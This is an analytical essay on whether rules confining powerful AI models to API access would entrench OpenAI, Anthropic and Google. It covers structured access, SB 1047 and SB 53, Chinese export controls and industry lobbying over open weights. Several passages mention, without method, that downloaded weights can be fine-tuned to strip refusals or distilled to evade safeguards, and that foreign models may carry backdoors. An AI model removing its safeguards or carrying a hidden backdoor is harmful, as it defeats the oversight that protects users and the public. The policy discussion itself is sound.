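# Do API-only mandates entrench the leading AI developers?

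## What an API-only mandate is and what entrenchment would mean

An API-only mandate is a legal rule that would let developers offer certain AI models, in practice the most capable ones, only as a service, and would forbid them to publish the files outsiders need to run the models themselves. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's computers and get answers back. Supporters argue that a company running such a service can refuse, monitor and cut off dangerous users, which nobody can do once the files are on the internet. Opponents answer that the rule would protect the leading companies, or incumbents, from competition. The incumbents are currently chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the 2024 fight over the California safety bill SB 1047, the opponents included Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz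 and many open-source advocates.

### Weights, hosting and the levels in between

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the files containing them, and enough hardware, can run the model and alter it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access through APIs. A hosted model is one available only through an API run by its developer or a partner the developer picks. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code or the licence sets conditions on use.

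Plenty lies between a wholly private model and a wholly public one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (a web page, say), cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. People who speak loosely of "open source" usually mean either of the last two, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. An API-only mandate would cut the scale between the API and the download. Leaving aside staged release, which is mostly a matter of timing, the levels differ in what a customer can do:

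| Level of access | Run it on own machines | Fine-tune it (train it further for a task) | Inspect the weights | Move it to another host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No |
| Web page or app | No | No | No | No |
| API | No | As far as the developer offers it | Only through tests the developer permits | Only among hosts the developer has chosen |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, within the licence | Yes | Yes |
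| Weights, code and training data | Yes | Yes, or retrain from scratch | Yes, with the data behind them | Yes |

The last column matters for competition because a customer who dislikes one provider of an open-weight model can take the same model, with any fine-tuning, to another company's servers. A customer who leaves the developer of a hosted model usually has to give up the model too. However, Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that downloading a model does not necessarily give the user its training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute it.

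### Structured access

The idea of keeping powerful models behind a controlled service grew out of practice. From 2020, OpenAI let approved customers use its language model GPT-3 only through a web page and an API. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane turned this practice into a theory. He argued that a trained model is both information (a file that people can copy and share) and a tool (something that writes an essay or sorts posts). Publishing the weights gives users both, while an API lets them use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it.

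Shevlane argues that developers can't solve the problem by publishing some of the information and withholding the dangerous part, because no amount of know-how permits only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive output. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so it was unusable as released, but users who found substitute code online could run it in full. A publisher also can't take information back once its effects turn out badly, and recipients can pass it on.

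Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through vetting, filters, monitoring and limits on the number of requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round these, either by fine-tuning the safeguards away or by training a copy on the model's outputs, known as distillation. This second kind rules out publishing the weights. It also brings safety into conflict with competition, because the barrier that stops a malicious user from removing a safeguard also stops a start-up from building a rival product on the same weights. Shevlane expected developers to offer vetted fine-tuning through the API, which would ease this conflict, though on the developer's terms.

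He responded to the objection that this centralises power in developers' hands by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that a central organisation could host models from many developers. He also doubted that publishing weights spreads power, because an open release lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over how others use it. He added that wide availability often favours those who already have power. Selling handcuffs to the public, for example, does not give everyone the power of arrest.

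I think the point about handcuffs is fair for citizens and police, but it helps much less on competition. That part of the chapter doesn't discuss rival firms. A start-up that downloads weights only wants the freedom to build, so it doesn't need a vote on how others use them.

Shevlane mostly described something developers could choose to do, though he raised the possibility of governments giving it legal backing. An API-only mandate is the strictest form of that backing, because it bars developers from publishing their models.

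### Direct bans and rules with a similar effect

A direct ban prohibits anyone from publishing the weights of a model above some threshold. Other rules leave publication legal but impose a duty that only a host can meet, or that a host can meet far more cheaply. The useful test is whether a developer could publish the weights and still comply.

Liability for modified copies could come close to a ban on publishing weights, depending on how far the liability extends. A company that hosts its model can see the fine-tuned versions, because they run on its servers, and can delete one that causes trouble. Once a developer publishes its weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If a court can hold that developer responsible for whatever a stranger's version does, publishing stays legal, but few companies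 would take the risk.

A duty to be able to shut a model down separates hosted models from open ones more sharply. A host can switch off its servers, but a developer that has released its weights can't recall every copy. Depending on the wording, the duty either amounts to a ban on open release because it covers every copy, or is a small burden because it covers only the copies the developer controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory "kill switches" among the ideas with support in both American parties.

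Export controls on weights can have the same effect, since posting a file on the open internet sends it to every country at once. But the American export rule of January 2025 left out open-weight models and covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In June 2026 the department applied export law to hosted models instead. Khawam writes that it required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic switched both off for all its customers because it could not check nationalities in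 real time.

Critics suspect that some companies prefer the indirect route. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while backing conditions that would remove what makes open models useful. This is an opinion piece, and whether the accusation is fair depends on the conditions themselves, but a company could use the tactic it describes.

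### Is there a ban in force?

As of 3 December 2026, neither China nor the US federal government had a direct ban on publishing model weights in force. This finding does not cover the EU, the UK or individual American states.

China has come closest to an API-only mandate. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain capabilities. Foreign customers could still use the same models through APIs and apps without a licence. This is close to an API-only rule for foreigners, but the draft also exempts technology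 already in the public domain and promises automatic authorisation for open-source releases. The draft would change little for open weights if the ministries grant that authorisation freely, but would effectively ban their release if the ministries withhold it.

The proposal had not been adopted when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared on 3 December, but a temporary duty to register such exports took effect immediately. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-affiliated account reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in November in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed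 export ban*. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the draft but does not prove one, since American companies had been restricting their strongest cyber models for months without such a rule.

Any API-only mandate would need thresholds, as the draft has, to determine which models it covers. A fixed threshold would cover more models each year as developers build larger ones, shutting open developers out of a growing share of the market. Alibaba, for example, plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A threshold based on ranking would only delay open developers, because they could publish a model once newer ones had overtaken it.

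The idea has been under discussion for longer in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in August 2025 that policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The same article describes a House bill, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency a powerful model for review before release. They could generally deploy the model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Either bill could stop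 a particular release, but neither is a general ban. Software companies are already lobbying. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported an appeal by the Business Software Alliance on 2 December.

### Three questions

People arguing about API-only mandates often conflate three separate questions: who sought the rule, what it would do to competition, and whether the safety gain would justify any loss of competition.

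Regulatory capture, which concerns who sought the rule, occurs when firms shape the regulation meant to restrain them so that it serves their interests. The evidence for it is in lobbying records and in who drafted what. Entrenchment is a question about competition. An API-only mandate entrenches incumbents if it makes their position harder to challenge than it would be if other developers remained free to publish their models' weights, so a company's present size doesn't prove entrenchment by itself. Since the incumbents already keep the weights of their strongest models private, a mandate would mainly bind other developers. A purely American mandate would also leave Chinese weights online for Americans to use, unless it barred them from doing so.

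A rule can entrench the leading AI developers even if they did not influence it. Suppose officials worried about biological weapons ban the release of model weights over the objections of every AI company. A start-up that had planned to build on the next open model would still lose it, and the leading developers would gain customers.

A rule can be right even if its supporters have selfish motives. OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly, Shevlane notes, because it feared people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation. The commercial motive does not affect whether that fear was justified, but it is a reason to have someone else check. The same caution applies to companies that profit from open weights. Whoever checks has to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and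 tools. If that risk is large, a mandate might be worth having even if it entrenches the companies that asked for it.

### Three channels of entrenchment

The most familiar way a mandate could entrench developers is through prices. When a model's weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to it, and competition among those sellers pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Under a mandate, the developer alone decides who may sell access. It would still face rival developers, so the loss to customers depends on how well the rivals' models can replace its own.

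A mandate could also make it harder for other firms to adapt existing models and enter the market. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Airbnb told congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". Building on Kimi let Anysphere avoid the expense of training a model from scratch. If only hosted models were available, a firm like Anysphere would need a developer's permission to build on its model, and that developer might sell a competing coding tool.

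The remaining way a mandate could entrench developers is by making customers dependent on a supplier's decisions. Shevlane sees it as a strength of APIs that the developer can change the rules over time, block users and withdraw capabilities. Those same powers put a business that has built its product on the model at constant risk, and someone other than the developer may make the decision, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Customers can become more dependent even as prices fall, so low prices don't show that a mandate would be harmless.

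## What SB 1047 required and why opponents called it a ban on open models

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest AI models legally responsible for catastrophes their models helped cause. No version prohibited publishing weights, but opponents called it a ban on open models because they thought no prudent company could publish weights under it, making it in effect an API-only mandate. Their case was strong against the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. It was weaker against the final text, which the legislature passed in late August, though part of it still applied.

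SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; a crime of similar scale committed by a model acting with little human oversight; or another harm of comparable severity.

### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August alone. The table compares the bill as introduced (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024), the changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed in June, and the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

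| | As introduced, February | Committee version, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or likely to perform about as well | Trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Same as June |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | All copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | The model, and the derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
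| When a fine-tuner becomes the responsible developer | Never | At 3×10^25 operations | At 3×10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
| Standard the developer must meet | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or else prevent their misuse | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost without labour, 30% for repeat violations | Same as February | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

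The performance clause in the first version was the broadest threshold. As developers learn to train more efficiently, it becomes cheaper to match the performance of a large 2024 model, so the clause would have covered smaller and smaller companies. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI, July 2024) reports that Wiener removed the clause and added the $100 million condition when the bill moved from the Senate to the Assembly. A state agency could have changed the 10^26 figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

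The shutdown duty caused the most alarm among open-source developers. The first version did not specify whose copies the duty covered. If its phrase "a person" meant anyone holding a copy, no developer could have complied once the weights were online. By early June the bill exempted copies obtained under a licence that the developer had not negotiated individually, which describes most open licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this wording was hard to interpret. The Assembly committee replaced it with a simpler rule about control, and wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because their downloads would contain no kill switch.

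The final text extended the control condition to the original model as well as its derivatives. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, this meant that a developer that had released its weights had no duty to shut down other people's copies. The amendments met the objection on this point, although Andreessen Horowitz (2024) still listed a "kill switch" among the bill's flaws on 2 August. The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down the machines of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines that only ran one, so a very large user of a downloaded model could still have lost its servers.

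### Who answered for a modified copy

The first version of the bill counted a copy of a covered model as a "derivative" no matter how much further training someone else gave it, and required the original developer to take reasonable steps to stop people from causing critical harm with derivatives. A later draft made the fine-tuner responsible once the extra training used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. As Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his newsletter article *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, developers then had to disclose enough for others to calculate that threshold. In June the committee replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed 3×10^25 operations.

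The committee's own analysts doubted that this made sense. The line left the original developer responsible for any copy whose extra training used up to nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model, even though a model's behaviour can change after very little extra training. The analysts cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments models process), which is 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens in the 50 to 100 examples after which OpenAI said fine-tuning begins to alter a model. They questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible".

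On 15 August Wiener added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, presented the change as protection for open source, since anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill. This helped start-ups that download models but not the companies that publish them. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, read it in *Guide to SB 1047* as leaving the original developer responsible for cheaper modifications.

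The $10 million threshold also mattered less at first than it appeared to, because a fine-tuner took over responsibility only after passing both that and the compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations. At the prices Understanding AI gave, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3×10^25 would have cost about $30 million. If someone had spent $20 million fine-tuning a downloaded model, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result.

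The final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excluded cheaper modifications. This was probably a drafting error, and it would have been a poor defence for a developer because the duties also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled". A model that someone could turn into a weapon for a few hundred dollars arguably fits that description.

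### Care and penalties

The final text replaced "reasonable assurance," a promise about an outcome, with "reasonable care," a standard of conduct. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster could defend itself by showing that it had done what a reasonable company would do. Relevant evidence included the quality of its written safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, and the bill as amended in August no longer named deletion of a model as a remedy.

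For a model that only just passed the cost threshold, the fine would have been about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a later one. These are small sums for a company like Meta. Damages would have been a larger risk, because the attorney general could also have sought compensation and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap, for a harm that might itself run to $500 million or more.

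The provision in SB 1047's final text that came closest to a ban barred developers from making a model available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It applied to both hosted and open models, but a host could cite its control over users as a reason the risk was acceptable, and a publisher of weights could not. The bill would therefore have worked as an API-only mandate for models whose risk was acceptable only with such controls. Developers could still have published the weights of models whose risk was acceptable without them.

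The number of models in that class would have depended on how a court measured risk, and the final text pointed towards marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, a developer is not liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This seems to mean that once one model was freely available, a developer could have published another of about the same strength with much less legal risk.

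### From liability to a ban

Opponents started from a point their critics accepted, that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Understanding AI gave the example of Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download and retrain to remove their refusals to help with bomb-making and cyberattacks. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom's staff and to lawmakers that the bill would discourage open release by making developers liable for scenarios they aren't equipped to prevent, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). He also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm.

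Understanding AI argued that if a law has several plausible readings and some carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will advise the client to play safe. For Meta, that would mean keeping its largest models private. The article also questioned whether a court would weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Truck makers don't have to certify that their trucks will never be used as bombs. A model that helps people attack computer systems may help those defending them even more, but the bill did not make clear whether a developer could use that as a defence.

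The article appeared before the August amendments, which considerably weakened its argument. The amended bill required reasonable care, a standard companies already work under. Brookings published a defence of the amended version on the grounds that existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already required such care of AI developers, so the bill mostly clarified what the duty meant. Andreessen Horowitz had disputed this account of the law in its letter, pointing out that contracts between developers and users govern most software and block many negligence claims.

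Andreessen Horowitz had a point on this narrower question. The final text voided any contract that shifted liability under the bill to a user in exchange for access, so an open licence could not have passed the risk on to people who downloaded the model. The shutdown duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled, but the duty of care covered derivatives generally. A court could also compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers, so a company that published weights might have had to defend its protocol against a norm set by companies that host and monitor all their models. The bill would have made open release of a covered model riskier than hosting it, but a company that had tested its model carefully could still have released it openly.

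Even if the bill had ended open releases of the models it covered, hosted models would not have been the only ones left, because smaller models fell below its thresholds. The largest open-weight model of the time, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's computing threshold. Start-ups could have kept building on it and on smaller models. Understanding AI expected strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones, but only if training costs rose moderately. If costs stayed under $100 million, the bill would cover almost nothing, and if they rose into the billions, perhaps no company would release its weights, whatever the law.

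Andreessen Horowitz thought the thresholds would soon cover start-ups, some of which had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. That was a reasonable forecast, but two of the firm's other claims were wrong. It cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as a sign of how quickly the bill's reach would grow, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and developers had trained those three from scratch. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the committee's June definition had already limited the main duties to whoever carried out the initial training or a very large fine-tuning run.

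The final step in the opponents' argument is that the bill would benefit companies selling hosted models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, warned in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further a trend towards a closed market concentrated in the hands of a few large companies. A milder joint letter (2024) from Mozilla and two organisations that develop and distribute open models, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but asked for changes that would spare the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle certification, while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, made a more general case at a July event at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, saying that open weights let more small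 players bring their ideas to market.

The argument that SB 1047 would have entrenched the leading developers is stronger for firms that build on open models than for firms that train them. Any developer able to spend $100 million on a single training run was already a large or richly funded company, and the bill placed the same duties on OpenAI, which opposed it, as on Meta. Start-ups would have missed out on the next, stronger generation of free models. That would have hurt competition, but it depended on how Meta judged its legal risk, and Meta, which gives models away for commercial reasons, could also stop for reasons unrelated to the bill.

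### The pricing rule that disappeared

Early versions of the bill contained a provision that directly affected the power of companies that host models, but neither side gave it much attention. Companies selling access to covered models, as well as cloud companies, would have had to publish uniform price schedules and avoid unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct when setting prices or granting access. This could have made it harder for a developer to charge a rival more than other customers or refuse to serve it. Calvin records that Wiener removed the requirement in August after start-ups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences. The amendments that made open release safer therefore also removed a protection for those who would depend on hosted models if developers stopped releasing open ones.

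### What Wiener and the sponsors replied

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", and more than 140 start-ups signed an open letter led by Y Combinator, by the count of From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill. Wiener answered the critics publicly and in the bill's text. In July he published a letter rebutting what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by the two firms, according to Fortune (2024). He stressed the bill's $100 million threshold and argued that developers were already liable under existing law. Later that month he told an audience at Y Combinator, "My goal is not to shut down open source," Understanding AI reported.

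Some objections were about vagueness rather than openness. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and one of the bill's best-known critics, told the same audience that he would have a hard time knowing what he needed to do to comply. The bill left the choice of tests and safeguards to developers, which the sponsors counted as a merit because a fixed list would soon be out of date. But such a rule is harder to follow for a developer with an unusual business model. A host can copy what other hosts do, while a developer that publishes weights would have had few precedents for what reasonable care looked like.

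Mowshowitz gave a blunter answer, which Understanding AI quoted: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He conceded the opponents' prediction but denied that it was an objection. The disagreement is then about whether the models that careful companies would have held back were dangerous, which the text of the bill can't settle.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The amended version passed the Assembly on 28 August by 48 to 16 and the Senate the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown by then, including among Democrats in Congress. Those on the House Science Committee warned Wiener in a letter that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California, as Meta had just decided to withhold some advanced models from Europe.

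Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, that smaller models could prove just as dangerous, and that the public might gain a false sense of security. He also worried that it could curtail innovation. His stated reasons did not include competition between AI companies or the release of weights, so the veto is not evidence that he accepted the argument about open models. If anything, his main complaint suggests that rules should cover more models, including smaller ones that developers commonly publish.

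### How SB 53 treats open release

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. According to the California State Senate, its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's recommendations guided Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's 10^26 threshold but drops most of what open developers had feared. Developers must publish basic information about new frontier models and report serious incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can meet these requirements whether they host a model or publish its weights, because none of them requires control over downloaded copies. If a company's framework ruled out releasing a dangerous model, the company would have to comply, but each company writes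 its own framework.

The difference is clearest on shutdown. In its analysis of a 2025 draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. The revenue test also works against entrenchment, because a young company that trains a very large model and gives it away has lighter duties than OpenAI or Google. SB 1047 would have treated all three alike.

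## Whether the companies that would gain have asked for such rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from an API-only mandate, but there is no public record of any of them asking for a general ban on publishing weights. Between 2023 and 2026 they asked instead for measures including licences for powerful models, mandatory testing and action against Chinese rivals, many of which publish their weights. Some of these rules would have been harder on open developers than on hosts. Whether this amounts to capture depends on what each company on either side of the dispute requested.

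### Licensing and SB 1047

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. People who suspect regulatory capture often start with this testimony, because the company with the best-known AI product was asking the government to decide who could build a stronger one. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies and open-source developers. The following week he and two other OpenAI founders wrote that projects below a high capability threshold should need no licence or audit.

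Altman did not say what a licence would require, and its effect on open weights depended on those requirements. A licence that required only tests would have left developers free to publish their weights, but only a developer that hosted its model could have met a duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model.

OpenAI did not consistently campaign for licensing. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He seems to have supported licensing in principle but not as a requirement OpenAI might soon face.

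SB 1047 was the first serious bill on which the leading developers had to take sides. OpenAI and Google opposed it. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, mainly so that the state would punish developers for harm instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. After Wiener adopted many of the changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three, said California should probably pass the bill.

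Two of the three incumbents therefore fought the bill that was supposed to entrench them, which is good evidence that they did not write it to protect themselves. Their opposition is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an API-only mandate. SB 1047 would have made hosts pay for tests and audits and exposed them to lawsuits, and a company may oppose a rule that is expensive for itself even if the rule is worse for its rivals. A ban on publishing weights, without those other requirements, would have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

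### OpenAI's request about Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. In March, OpenAI's submission to a White House call for ideas on AI policy described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, compared it with the telecoms company Huawei, and warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. OpenAI proposed that countries in the top tier for access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

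Reporters read this as a call to ban DeepSeek. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company did not want to stop people from using such models, but wanted export rules that would let more countries buy American computing power if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. Even by that account, OpenAI would have gained if foreign customers had to give up a cheap competitor to get American computing power.

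The request was about where a model came from. It would have covered DeepSeek's hosted service as well as its downloadable files, and left Meta free to publish Llama. OpenAI published two open-weight models of its own that August. But as Chinese companies take over open-weight development, a rule against Chinese models comes closer to a rule against open models. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described open weights as a category China dominated.

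Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered several such rules in 2025. According to a summary of the report by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. It also circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Few cloud companies would have given that guarantee for a model they had not built. Officials who worried about innovation stopped all these plans.

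The same report contains the only direct allegation that the leading developers have asked for a ban. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. Lawfare repeated the claim but relied on Axios, so it is not a second source. The phrase "or their allies" leaves open whether any company made the proposals itself. Officials were also divided over Chinese models, so someone on one side had reason to describe the other as a tool of the labs. The allegation may well be true, but nobody has published a document or named a lobbyist that would let an outsider check it.

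### The quarrel over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security. Much of the dispute therefore took place before anyone could download the model.

Dean Ball posted a long comment on X the next day. He had advised the Trump White House on AI and helped write its 2025 AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models. A month before the post he had announced that he was joining OpenAI (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026), and he was now its head of strategic futures. Ball praised K3, argued that open models discourage investment in AI, and said the administration would probably want to act against Chinese models. He wrote that it would not need a ban because it could "create large amounts of regulatory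 risk" around using them (News Anyway, *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3*, 2026). His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin reporting that Chinese models may contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways for someone else to control them.

Such a bulletin could work without forbidding anything. Banks have to persuade their supervisors that they manage their risks, so a compliance officer who reads an official warning about backdoors has a strong reason to reject the model, even if nobody has found one. The government would not have to pass a law or defend its evidence in court. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) called this protectionism without the usual burden of proof, since a trade case requires the government to show that foreign sellers are underpricing and that domestic companies are harmed as a result.

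David Sacks, an investor and outside AI adviser to the White House, responded that "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" was "completely unacceptable". He called the leading closed labs a duopoly in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Sacks had already asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball answered that he had made a prediction and was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". He said he supported open source until AI became too dangerous.

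Readers disagreed about whether to believe him. Stout took the remark as a prediction. Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI Pits LLM Giants* left open whether Ball expected the policy or wanted it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long worked on open models, described Ball as personally supportive of them. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, quoted Ball's post as saying he "might be fine" with open models at K3's level of risk, but thought Ball's real concern was OpenAI's revenue.

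It is more plausible that Ball was predicting a quiet campaign of official warnings than lobbying for one, since someone lobbying for one would have little reason to describe it to the public in advance. The campaign was also already partly under way. One of Axios's sources said the administration's current approach was slower and more durable than a ban, and relied on procurement rules, threats of an Entity List designation and public pressure. Ball pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had stopped their staff using Chinese AI, which had sent regulated companies a message. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied with insults and said the restrictions had come about through a "democratic process".

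Sacks's accusation went well beyond what Ball had written. He inferred the wishes of two companies from one employee's post, in which Anthropic had no part. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* offered better evidence, reporting that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate models quickly and manage risks. OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into this framework, which could turn out to be harmless to open developers or could shut them out.

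### The open-weights letter

The industry responded to talk of restrictions with a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July. Twenty-five organisations signed at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Hugging Face, Mozilla and SpaceX also signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers on 2 August, and Truthout reported more than 270 a day later. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios and others credit Nvidia.

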